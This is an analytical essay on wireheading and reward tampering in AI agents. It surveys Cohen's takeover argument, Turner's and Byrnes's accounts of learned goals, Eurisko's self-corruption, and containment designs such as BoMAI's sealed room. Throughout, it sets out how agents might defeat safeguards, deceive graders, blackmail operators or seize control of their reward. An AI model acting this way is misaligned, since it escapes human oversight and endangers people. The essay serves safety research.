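- **The box hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The camera hypothesis:** reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident in the box hypothesis and 1% confident in the camera hypothesis. For the first thousand days, the camera has a clear view of the box, so both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how well it predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here it multiplies both by 1, so the agent is still 99% confident in the box hypothesis after a thousand days, and would be after a million days like these.

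The agent can learn more by holding a card that says 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, the camera hypothesis predicts 1, and the reward is 1. If the agent treats the result as certain, the probability of the box hypothesis drops to zero. If the agent started out 99% confident in the box hypothesis and allows a 1% chance that an error produced the result, the two hypotheses become about equally likely, since 0.99 × 0.01 is almost the same as 0.01 × 1. A second trial with the same outcome makes the agent about 99% confident in the camera hypothesis.

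Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has left. Assume that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that showing the card earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and that a trial wastes one step's reward if it is false. With N steps left and a probability p for the camera hypothesis, a trial pays if:

*0.4 × p × N > 0.6 × (1 − p)*

At a probability of 1%, the agent should try the card if it has at least 149 steps left. At one in a billion, it would need about 1.5 billion steps. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards should try the card only if the probability is above roughly 23%.

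### Six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors list six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding out more.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
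4. Experiments are cheap compared with what it stands to gain.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would let it take control from people.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will usually beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four, the agent tests the hypotheses and comes to care about what the camera sees. Adding the last two makes the outcome catastrophic. People would switch off an agent that merely covered its camera, so its best plan for long-term reward is to prevent anyone from intervening and then spend every available resource on making its reward more secure.

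In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gave deliberately optimistic estimates of how often the assumptions would fail among very advanced agents whose developers took no care to avoid those assumptions. He gave a 40% chance that the second assumption would fail for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that the third would fail for at least 35%, and only a 5% chance that the sixth would fail for even 1%. He warned readers not to infer from these estimates which assumptions he thinks are more likely to fail, because he chose them only as numbers he would defend against a more optimistic critic.

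### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. The theory "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one about a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game, so the program would never find the second theory worth testing. He thinks the difference in simplicity is smaller for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they have to understand cameras and computers anyway.

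One of the interviewers suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe that reward is whatever the camera sees except when its trainers say otherwise. The exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated but does not refute it. He thought enough of these exceptions might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted others to investigate.

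The other interviewer asked why an agent would take over the world when it could just edit its own memory to record the maximum reward. Cohen answered that it would need to do both, because otherwise somebody would notice the edit and shut it down. He also didn't expect other AI systems to keep it in check. If they also wanted to control their rewards, the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Both answers depend on the agent planning far ahead, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

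Everitt and colleagues describe agents that learn from feedback and have no motive to fake it. This is compatible with the result of Cohen and his co-authors, because the agents differ in what their designers told them about the feedback. A direct learner starts with a rule for interpreting its evidence, and under that rule, a reading from a covered camera can count as no evidence about what people want. The card trick would then leave the agent 99% confident in the box hypothesis, as before. Cohen and his co-authors show that the agent could not have learned this rule from the feedback, so the designers have to supply it. The theorem about corrupted rewards has the same implication, and Everitt and colleagues also say that the designers must specify the rule. Even then, the remaining 1% could give the agent a slight reason to cover the camera as well as improve the world.

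The first assumption has been the most contested. Some critics hold that training with reward does not make an agent want reward, so the agent may never care what its reward depends on. Cohen asks them to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score in each new game and do it, which he regards as deliberately maximising reward. His critics reply that a monk can know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Similarly, an agent might understand exactly where its reward comes from but want something else, and a player who wants a high score may not want to get it by cheating. Cohen answers that an agent's deeper reasons make no difference if it is in fact trying to raise its reward. That answer would be enough if the agent pursued reward by any available means, but playing new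 games well does not show that it would also rig the score.

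## Whether a trained agent comes to want its reward

The proofs about idealised agents begin with a stated goal, such as maximising reward or applying a particular utility function. A trained agent's designers don't state its goal this way. They choose a reward function and a training method, and the agent acquires whatever dispositions the training instils. An agent that comes to want reward has a motive to wirehead as soon as it gets the chance. Training may remove that motive, without anyone writing a utility function, if the agent comes to want something else.

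### Gold, or the reward for gold

Tyler and Welch disagreed about this in their 2009 thread. Tyler was responding to a blog post that defined reward-seeking as planning for a future that the agent will consider good when that future arrives. The hedonistic agent follows much the same rule, and Tyler agreed that a system following it would wirehead. But he saw no reason why training with rewards must produce one.

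Tyler's example is an agent whose trainers reward it whenever it finds gold. The agent might conclude that its goal is to find gold or to maximise its reward, and as long as a reward follows every find, it can't easily tell which is right. Cohen's agent faced a similar puzzle with the box and the camera, but it already wanted reward and only had to work out what caused it, whereas Tyler's agent has yet to settle what it wants. If it settles on gold, it will regard wireheading as a terrible way to get gold. Tyler suggested that the people he cited, who decline cocaine, came to their goals this way.

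Welch replied that an agent's apparent goals are only secondary reinforcers, meaning things it has learned to treat as good because reward used to follow them. A dog learns to like the sound of a clicker when its trainer pairs it with treats, and the liking fades when the treats stop. Welch thought a liking for gold would depend on reward in the same way. He compared the agent to an ape that presses a button to get sweets from a machine, one at a time. If the ape discovers that smashing the machine with a rock releases 10,000 sweets, it will lose interest in the button.

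Welch also argued that a gold-seeker must contain an internal measure of gold, because it has to estimate how much gold each direction will yield to choose between turning left and turning right. He claimed that once it understood its own workings, it would see that its real aim was to raise this estimate. He later used the same argument against Dewey. It fails in both cases because an agent can use an estimate to compare directions without planning to raise the estimate. This objection doesn't affect his point about secondary reinforcers, which concerns what experience does to an agent. A gold-seeker that would never choose to stimulate its own reward circuit might still lose interest in gold if it stimulated the circuit by accident.

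Tyler's remedy was to build in the belief, with probability exactly 1, that the agent's purpose is to collect gold. Bayes' rule can never lower that probability, because every rival hypothesis starts at zero and stays there. Welch doubted that designers could hold some of a system's beliefs fixed without making it less intelligent, and thought nobody would know how much less until working systems existed. A more basic problem is that an agent can believe it has a purpose without wanting to fulfil it, just as someone can be certain that his parents raised him to run the family business and still not want to run it.

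The most useful evidence in the thread is Welch's account of himself. He was sure that his own goal was pleasure, but he expected a lifetime of conditioned desires to keep him, for a long time, from wanting to wirehead. This counts against Tyler's view that an agent can't be kept from wireheading once it thinks it exists to seek pleasure. It also fits badly with Welch's own claim that AI systems will wirehead if they are able to and are clever enough to understand what they are.

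### How reward shapes an agent

Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target explains how Tyler's gold-seeker could arise. *Two notions of a goal* takes up this argument, which Turner made in 2022 for policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. By Turner's definition, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing it without the reward.

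Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. Those computations probably involved the rubbish and the bin, not the button. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious reason to want the button pressed. It can predict that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press buttons and would then put less rubbish in bins.

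Turner accepts that the same process could produce an agent that wants reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. But he claims that training does not create such thoughts automatically, so anyone who predicts them has to explain where they come from.

He had to answer two common arguments that training by its nature leads to reward-seeking. One relies on proofs that certain learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of the value of each situation and repeatedly passes those values back to the situations that lead there. An agent might be able to earn 0.1 points per step by staying at home, or travel 300 steps to a drug worth 1,000 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at home forever is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 10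 points. The journey is worth 1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 49, so an agent that follows the finished table goes to the drug.

But an agent that learns only from its own experience has to reach the drug before it can record the 1,000 points in the table. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore have little bearing on agents that explore selectively.

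Selective exploration protects an agent less the longer it trains. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button in each training episode. The chance that it presses the button at least once is about 1% over 10,000 episodes, but over 10 million it is almost certain to do so. Once it does, the reward will make another press more likely.

The other argument is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main aim in life. Selection also cannot separate things that always occur together. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching exits and reaching red objects. These objections show that the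 selection argument is incomplete, but they don't show that agents are unlikely to want reward.

Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it, much as parents keep cocaine away from small children. So his account still relies on restriction at first. A barrier protects the robot's goal while the goal forms, and the goal then gives the robot a reason to leave the button alone.

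### Foresight in place of experience

An agent might not have to try tampering to learn that it increases its reward. Welch said in 2009 that an agent could estimate the value of modifying itself from how similar the modification was to things it had already experienced. A planning agent could calculate the reward it would get from tampering.

Turner illustrated his answer with an agent that has received one point for each raspberry it collected. It then comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100 points at the end. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and never receives the reward that would change it. A critic objected that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it must also be able to predict the reward, and would seek it. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program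 that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry.

They were describing different agents. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward enters the maze because 100 points is more than one. One that ranks plans by what it has learned to value, in this case raspberries, stays outside if entering would mean 50 fewer raspberries over its lifetime. The proofs about self-modification rely on a similar distinction, but in that case the designers chose which kind of agent to build. Which kind training produces depends on the learning method and on what happened early in training, and nobody yet knows how to predict it reliably.

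A stronger reply to Turner is that real feedback is rarely as accurate as in his example, where a robot learns to value clean rooms because reward and clean rooms went together throughout its training. Suppose that people grade 100 of an agent's answers and make five predictable mistakes. An agent that tries to answer correctly gets 95 marks, while one that works out what the graders will approve of gets 100. Training then favours the second agent in every batch of answers, even if neither agent ever tries tampering or enters an unexplored maze.

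Other influences on training could outweigh a five-mark difference, for example if correct answers are much easier for the network to represent than graders' opinions. An agent that aims at its graders' approval has a motive to deceive them, or to threaten them if it can. This is wireheading in Armstrong's broad sense, although the agent does not yet want a number in a computer's memory.

Limiting the claim to policy-gradient methods provides less safety than it seems to. These methods don't plan, but they can train a network that does, and that network may even contain its own learning process that seeks reward. Whether such a process develops depends on the details of the training and the tasks.

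Language models weaken Turner's case in a different way. His robot learned to deal with rubbish before it found out about reward. A language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. In 2025, Turner accepted that he had overlooked this in 2022, and withdrew his argument that systems would know nothing about reward early in training. He also thought that a model might come to imitate the clever AI systems that chase reward in many stories. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that usually prefers reward to completing its task and interferes with the reward signal to get it. By then, experimenters had trained language models on mild gaming to see whether they would go on to tamper with the reward signal, and Turner took the results as support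 for his view.

It will be hard to tell who is right by watching what agents do, because an agent can seek reward for the sake of something else. Suppose an agent cares only about raspberries but is rewarded for collecting blueberries. If training compares whole policies at the end of each episode and keeps the ones with the highest scores, the agent should collect blueberries so that training preserves its preference for raspberries. If training instead strengthens whatever the agent was doing just before each reward, the same agent should avoid blueberries, because collecting them would change what it cares about.

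### Desires that training keeps revising

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems might learn as brains do, developed a related account in 2025. In his account, people and future brain-like AI run two learning processes at once, one that updates beliefs and one that updates desires. Finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what someone believes but not what they want, while enjoying a new hobby gives them a new desire. When the agent considers a plan, it judges the plan by its existing desires. Any reward comes afterwards and changes those desires.

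Byrnes gives the example of an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily want to short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knows all about wiring. Shorting the wire would stop the button from working and stop the agent from caring about the button, both of which it would consider bad given its present desires. If it did short the wire, perhaps by accident, the reward would change its desires and it would want to do so again.

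This is Dewey's defence applied to a learned goal, and it has the same limit as the prime counter. If people meant to use the button to report that the agent had done well, an agent that seizes the button has already wireheaded, even if it never tampers with the wire.

One critic thought that even this stopping point was too fragile to rely on. A simple agent might be content with a video of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a still smarter one would follow the wire to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video, because no reward follows it. He argued that understanding the wire would not change what the agent wants, because understanding alone brings no reward. He does not think that anyone becomes addicted to a drug by learning how it works. Welch had said that an agent could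 come to want tampering by association, but Welch's description of his own desires supports Byrnes.

Byrnes does not find his account very reassuring. The longer the second process runs, the more closely an agent's desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human approval counts towards reward, the agent might learn to get approval by kidnapping people's families. Designers could stop or slow the process before the match becomes too close, but Byrnes thinks halting it altogether after a fixed time is too crude. They might instead find the agent's concept of human flourishing, turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent later learning from weakening it. Tyler liked a similar idea that Welch suggested in 2009, which was to condition a system to have useful beliefs and then switch off learning in part of its network.

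Freezing an agent's desires causes a different problem when the world changes. People can consult their own reactions to decide whether a new situation counts as flourishing. An agent with a frozen concept of flourishing has no such reactions, so its judgement may depend on accidents of how it learned the concept. One commenter thought Byrnes underestimated current AI systems, which already judge unfamiliar moral cases quite well.

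An agent may also prevent its own desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI system might likewise avoid experiences that would change what it wants. As with a realistic agent, this is good only if its desires are the ones its designers intended.

### Rats, patients and soldiers

People's refusal to wirehead cannot settle the dispute between Tyler and Welch while they lack the means to do it. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would need subjects who had real access to direct reward, understood what it would do to them, and had not yet tried it. No study of animals or people has met all three conditions.

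In 1954, Olds and Milner gave rats a lever that rewarded them directly, and in later experiments some rats kept pressing such levers when they could have been eating. These results support Welch's claim that experiencing direct reward can displace an animal's other goals, even one as basic as eating. They also support keeping such levers out of reach. But the rats could not foresee that the lever would change what they wanted, so they could not refuse it for that reason. Turner and Byrnes would both expect an agent that tries wireheading to want more of it.

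A human patient knows much more about what is happening. Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported in 1986 on a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. She began to stimulate herself compulsively and neglected her family and her health. Evidently a person who is attached to other people and partly understands the device can still fail to resist it once the habit has formed. But this is a single case, and relief from severe pain would be a strong motive even for someone who did not care about reward itself. Her doctors had also given her the device as a treatment, so she did not have to decide whether to start wireheading.

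Drugs offer evidence about many more people. Tyler thought they were a good enough stand-in for wireheading because they reproduce the problem in some users. Welch disagreed because drugs are expensive and wear off. He suggested that most people avoid cocaine because its short high is followed by a long period of misery, which makes it a bad way to maximize reward over a lifetime. He expected the problem to be far worse if people had a button on their heads that gave them an unlimited free high. On this view, a far-sighted reward maximizer would also refuse drugs, so refusing them doesn't show that people want anything other than reward.

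Lee Robins's follow-up of American veterans of the Vietnam War supports restricting access. Heroin was cheap and easy to get in Vietnam, and many soldiers used it. Most of those who became addicted there did not become addicted again after they returned home, where the drug was harder to get.

But the veterans also left the war and went back to families, jobs and neighbourhoods where few people used heroin, so the study cannot isolate the effect of access. Its results also count against Welch's prediction that one taste would make an agent instantly and lastingly addicted. These men had far more than one taste, and many could have found heroin in America, but their other goals survived or came back.

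### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine comes closer to testing what people want, because it offers a perfect delusion to someone who has not yet tried it. Tomasik (2014), in *How likely is wireheading*, describes a version that would make its user believe that they, their family and the whole world were perfectly happy. He explains why people would refuse it by giving them a utility function that covers more than their own happiness:

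*utility = my happiness + 0.5 × happiness of child 1 + 0.5 × happiness of child 2*

Suppose a parent's happiness is 7 out of 10 and each child's is 8, for a utility of 15. In the machine, the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but each child's would fall to 4 because they would have lost a parent. Utility would fall to 14, so the parent refuses. Once connected, the parent would believe everyone was at 10 and calculate a utility of 20. The refusal depends on the parent applying their present utility function to what would really happen, as a current-utility agent does.

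Tomasik argues this without presenting data. Philosophers who ran surveys found that people's reasons for refusing an experience machine are less clear. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, and whether they would leave. Many preferred to stay. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, they should have wanted to leave, so some of the usual reluctance to enter seems to be an attachment to the life one already has. In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to reduce this kind of bias by asking people to choose for a stranger. Far fewer rejected the machine than when he asked them about entering it themselves.

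These surveys weaken Tyler's claim that people have come to care about the real world for its own sake. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people have no motive to wirehead, because attachment to one's present life is also a reason not to enter the machine. An agent that protects whatever it currently values will refuse to enter but, once inside, will also refuse to leave, as Byrnes's account also predicts. The surveys also concern an imaginary machine, and people may not know what they would do with a real one.

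Byrnes thinks people are choosier than either side assumes. He imagines offering a mathematician different ways to feel as though she had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. She would turn down a pill that gave her a false memory of solving it, and also one that produced the same good feeling without any achievement, because that is just a drug. But he thinks some mathematicians would accept if someone secretly gave them a real solution and let them take the credit. In his view, the desire to solve the problem comes from curiosity and the wish for admiration, and people who refuse a short cut to pleasure will often take one to admiration. So people may resist tampering with the reward itself but still game what produces it.

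### Where people and machines differ

Evolution has long shaped what humans find rewarding. According to Tomasik, if a drug were common enough in a species' environment, evolution would eventually favour animals that did not find it very rewarding. He adds that boredom keeps animals from exhausting themselves to death by exploiting a single source of reward. People also can't change their beliefs at will, because the parts of the brain that control decisions have no direct connection to those that store beliefs. Someone fleeing a predator, for example, can't decide to believe they are relaxing on a beach.

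A newly trained machine has none of this history unless its designers supply a substitute, and a program may be able to edit its own code far more easily than a person can operate on their own brain. So even if people do resist wireheading, the reason may be features of their rewards and bodies that the machine lacks. One of Turner's critics argued more broadly that human desires such as the fear of death do not look like the product of reinforcement learning alone. *Two notions of a goal* replies to this kind of appeal to evolution that people are born wanting very few specific things, such as to suckle, and acquire most of their goals from feedback during their lives. If that is right, the comparison with trained agents still holds for most of what people want, though the feedback may work differently.

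*Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning for as long as they act, whereas an agent whose training has ended only acts. This should make such an agent safer than a person in one respect. A person who tries heroin once may want it more the next day, but a language model that tampers with a test after its training has ended does not become more inclined to tamper, because no reward changes its network. It can still tamper if training has already given it a motive. And if its developers let it keep learning from rewards while it works, a single successful act of tampering could change what it wants, as it did for the rats.

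## Restricting what the agent can reach, plan for and know

If experiencing direct reward even once can change what an agent wants, its designers have good reason to prevent it. Curt Welch drew this conclusion in his 2009 exchange with Tyler. He expected an agent that had never wireheaded to keep pursuing its ordinary goals, and he suggested several ways to stop it from ever starting.

### Welch's safeguards

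Welch wanted designers to make tampering difficult, teach the agent that modifying itself is bad, and put strong pain sensors on the parts it should leave alone. An agent that tried to open its processor box would feel pain before it got any reward, so it would never learn that there was a reward inside. He thought pain similarly discourages people from cutting themselves open. He also wanted to keep the agent ignorant of what it was, so that it would not know wireheading was possible.

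Pain works well on an agent that learns by association, but an agent that plans can accept it in exchange for more reward later. Suppose that opening the box loses the agent 500 points once, and that tampering then raises its reward from 0.6 to 1 at every step. The agent gains 0.4 per step, so it recovers the loss in 1,250 steps and gains from then on. Welch described another way around the sensors, in which the agent builds a machine to do the operation, straps itself down so that it cannot back out, and presses a button to start. The agent would never have pressed that button before, so it would not associate the button with pain.

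He therefore conceded that "all bets are off" once an agent understands what it is. If it also had the physical means, it would wirehead unless a hardware protection prevented it. He also doubted that agents would stay ignorant, because they might one day be able to look up experiments in which other AI systems had wireheaded. He speculated about a society in which only a few AI systems, working as AI engineers, know the truth and need constant resetting because they tend to wirehead.

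Two years later, in Tyler's thread about Dewey's paper, Welch explained his idea of an arms race between safeguards and intelligence. If the safeguards fall behind, the smartest agents wirehead and die out, and intelligence stops growing until the safeguards catch up. Any limit on how good the safeguards can become therefore also limits how intelligent agents can become. One safeguard he had in mind was to entangle the reward with the machinery that pursues it, so that an agent trying to separate them would destroy itself before it got any reward.

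This arms race is tolerable only if a failed safeguard does little harm. Welch described wireheading as a disease that kills off the agents that catch it. But if Cohen is right that an advanced agent would take control from people to secure its reward, people might not survive to improve the safeguards.

### Limits on reach

A limit on reach puts the measure, or whatever feeds into it, where the agent's actions cannot affect it. Lenat needed such a limit for Eurisko because the program corrupted its own evaluation in two ways. First, one of its rules claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. Second, Yampolskiy quotes Lenat as saying that when he left the program running overnight, he often found it "dead" the next morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as highly as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of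 the night.

Eurisko's rules could alter any of its code, including any safeguards that Lenat's team wrote there. The team eventually created a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

Different kinds of tampering require such a layer to protect different things. Locking the evaluation rules prevents the overnight shutdown, but it does not stop a rule from adding its own name to a list of discoverers, because that changes a record the evaluation relies on, not the evaluation itself. The protected code must therefore also control which rules get credit.

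A protected layer does not stop a program from exploiting a flaw in a measure without changing the measure itself. Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets for a war game. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat had no objection, because he wanted to win the tournament.

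Yampolskiy's review covers hidden reward functions, as well as defences that rely on the agent's aversions or on other agents:

| Defence | Intended effect | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | The agent cannot alter it | Likely to work below human level, likely to backfire with superintelligent systems |
| Reset the reward function regularly | The agent can edit it, but each edit soon expires | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
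| Build in revulsion | The agent avoids trying to change its reward function | Similar weaknesses to hiding the function |
| Impose outside controls | Others detect wireheading and stop it | Rules are unlikely to work well on machines, but a network of machines might police its members |
| Rely on competition | Agents that wirehead lose out to those that do not | Likely to apply up to human level, but a superintelligent system may have no rivals |

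Resetting is the weakest of these. If each edit lasts ten steps, the agent can spend one step in ten renewing it and collect the maximum reward in between. Yampolskiy finds some support in biology for making reward functions inaccessible. People cannot directly rewrite their own DNA or neurons, and some regions of the human genome have changed very little over evolutionary time. The genome is a poor comparison, however, because natural selection can preserve a region by eliminating organisms in which it has changed, even if nothing prevents the change itself.

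### Limits on planning and knowledge

Tampering often means giving up some reward at first to get more later, so an agent that counts only near-term rewards has less reason to try it. That is why Cohen exempts sufficiently short-sighted agents from his argument about the box and the camera. A short horizon does not help if tampering brings reward immediately. It also removes the agent's reason to do useful work that is rewarded only after the horizon.

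Limiting what the agent knows is meant to stop it from finding a tampering plan at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested adversarial blinding, in which training prevents an agent from representing some part of its surroundings, such as the process that generates its reward. Suppose a camera on the ceiling determines a cleaning robot's reward. While the robot's neural network learns to represent the room, a second network tries to predict the camera's position from that representation. Training penalises the robot's network whenever the second network succeeds. If the method works, the robot's representation contains no usable information about the camera's position, so the robot cannot plan to cover it.

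Amodei and colleagues proposed this for further research but did not test it. The idea has at least two weaknesses. The robot might still cover the camera by accident, and if this raised its reward, training would make it more likely to do so again. A capable agent may also infer what its designers try to hide. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposes an agent that works in a closed room, accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer the existence of the outside world without observing it.

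### An agent in a sealed room

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed this agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), before Cohen and Hutter published the argument about the box and the camera. It is a variant of AIXI that is supposed to have no incentive to gain power outside its room, even if it knows exactly how.

The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator, and the computer has no connection to the outside world. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining steps. The agent cannot affect the outside world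 until the operator leaves, and by then its reward for the episode is fixed.

Neither the sealed room nor the limit on planning would be enough alone. Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step. With only the room, an agent that plans beyond the current episode could persuade the operator to do something after leaving that secures full reward for the next 100 episodes. With only the limit on planning, an agent could spend three steps taking control of its reward, earning nothing meanwhile, and then collect 1 for each of the other seven, for a total of 7 instead of 6.

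| Design | Honest work | Seizing control of the reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room, counts only this episode | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Sealed room, counts all 101 episodes | 606 | 1,006 | Seizes control |
| No room, counts only this episode | 6 | 7 | Seizes control |

The design therefore combines the two remedies. The room restricts what the agent can reach, while caring only about the current episode is both a limit on its planning and a choice about what it values. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also describes a version with a different goal, which still needs the room. This agent receives no reward and tries to tell the operator things that will improve the operator's forecasts. Without the room, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

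The tie in the first row means the agent has no reason to seek power outside, but also no reason to avoid causing harm there. If it needed the door open before the episode ended, it would lose the remaining rewards, so it would prefer honest work.

A planning window that moves forward with the agent can give it a reason to rewrite its later self. Dividing the work into episodes also avoids this problem. BoMAI counts rewards up to the same final step throughout an episode, so what it tries to maximise stays the same.

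These limits need not make the agent incompetent. It lets a human mentor choose its actions in some episodes, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Its designers proved that it consults the mentor less and less, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor. But nobody could run it, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

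### What the agent believes about the outside world

The room prevents outside events from affecting the current episode's rewards, but the agent also has to believe this. The operator types in a reward and the computer stores it. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number the operator typed or the number in the computer's memory. As with the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit all the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second hypothesis might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number.

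Cohen and his co-authors try to prevent this by adjusting the agent's initial beliefs. The agent considers many possible models of the world. Each can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode. The initial weight of a model depends partly on ℓ:

*weight is proportional to β to the power of ℓ*

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 0.5, needing 20 extra cells reduces a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

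This penalises models that predict more reward from tampering. To predict that an action will lead the operator to alter the memory later, a model must compute what will happen outside before it can produce the current episode's rewards. It therefore needs memory for both the outside world and the room, while a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends needs memory only for the room. In their 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count the internal states of the program that computes the model, since these can store information too.

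They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Their theorem is:

*as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1*

The proof first shows that the agent's preferred model becomes accurate with enough experience. If the penalty is harsh enough, this model will very probably also use no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world. Cohen and colleagues assume that any accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than that, so the agent's preferred model must then be benign.

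The result depends on these assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those the agent considers.
- Accurate models that are not benign need more memory during an episode than the true model.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for the assumption about memory from a public leaderboard of learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median and used the width of its largest hidden layer as a rough measure of memory. Widths ranged from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. These networks also learned separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside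 world to a room. Cohen and colleagues say a next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. The true model needs memory too, so a harsher penalty lowers its starting weight and may delay that point. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

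### Manipulation inside the room

The agent still wants high reward, and the operator still supplies it, so the agent has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Deceiving the operator to get high reward is wireheading in Armstrong's broad sense, and the room does not prevent it.

Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because if a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, a team can return with a better understanding of the problem, get a new proposal, and ask in a later episode for the best argument against it. They also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. These measures help only if people eventually discover their mistakes. If they act on a persuasive but faulty proposal before finding the flaw, it can harm the outside world even though the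 agent had no interest in doing so.

They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. Doing so would also mean giving up any useful answer the agent had provided, and an operator who is unknowingly acting for the agent may not realise there is anything to refrain from doing.

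### Getting others to act

Restricting an agent's own actions may not be enough if it can get someone else to act for it. Tyler makes this objection to both built-in revulsion and pain sensors. Welch's surgical machine would act for the agent without involving any other person or agent.

Cohen and colleagues' design partly addresses this objection. The operator is the only third party available, and anything the operator does outside comes too late to affect the rewards the agent plans for. This protection depends on the limit on planning as well as the walls. It also does not apply to an agent that sends messages over the internet during an episode, as many useful assistants would need to do, because that agent could get help in time to affect its reward.

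### The cost of ignorance

Yampolskiy warns that a system without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access. Keeping a system ignorant of how people measure its work could reduce its capability even more. For example, a programming assistant has to understand tests to write good software, but that knowledge could also help it fake a passing result.

Limiting what an agent knows can also undermine the remedy of changing its goal, because an agent with a goal about the world has to understand how its evidence about the world arises. Tyler's planet-cooling machine must understand its thermometers to aim at the temperature itself instead of the readings. If it knew nothing about them, it could not plan to freeze them, but it also could not tell when their readings were false.

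### A motive that remains

A barrier does not remove the agent's incentive to reach what is behind it. If the agent can try as often as it likes, even a strong barrier may eventually fail. For example, if each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%.

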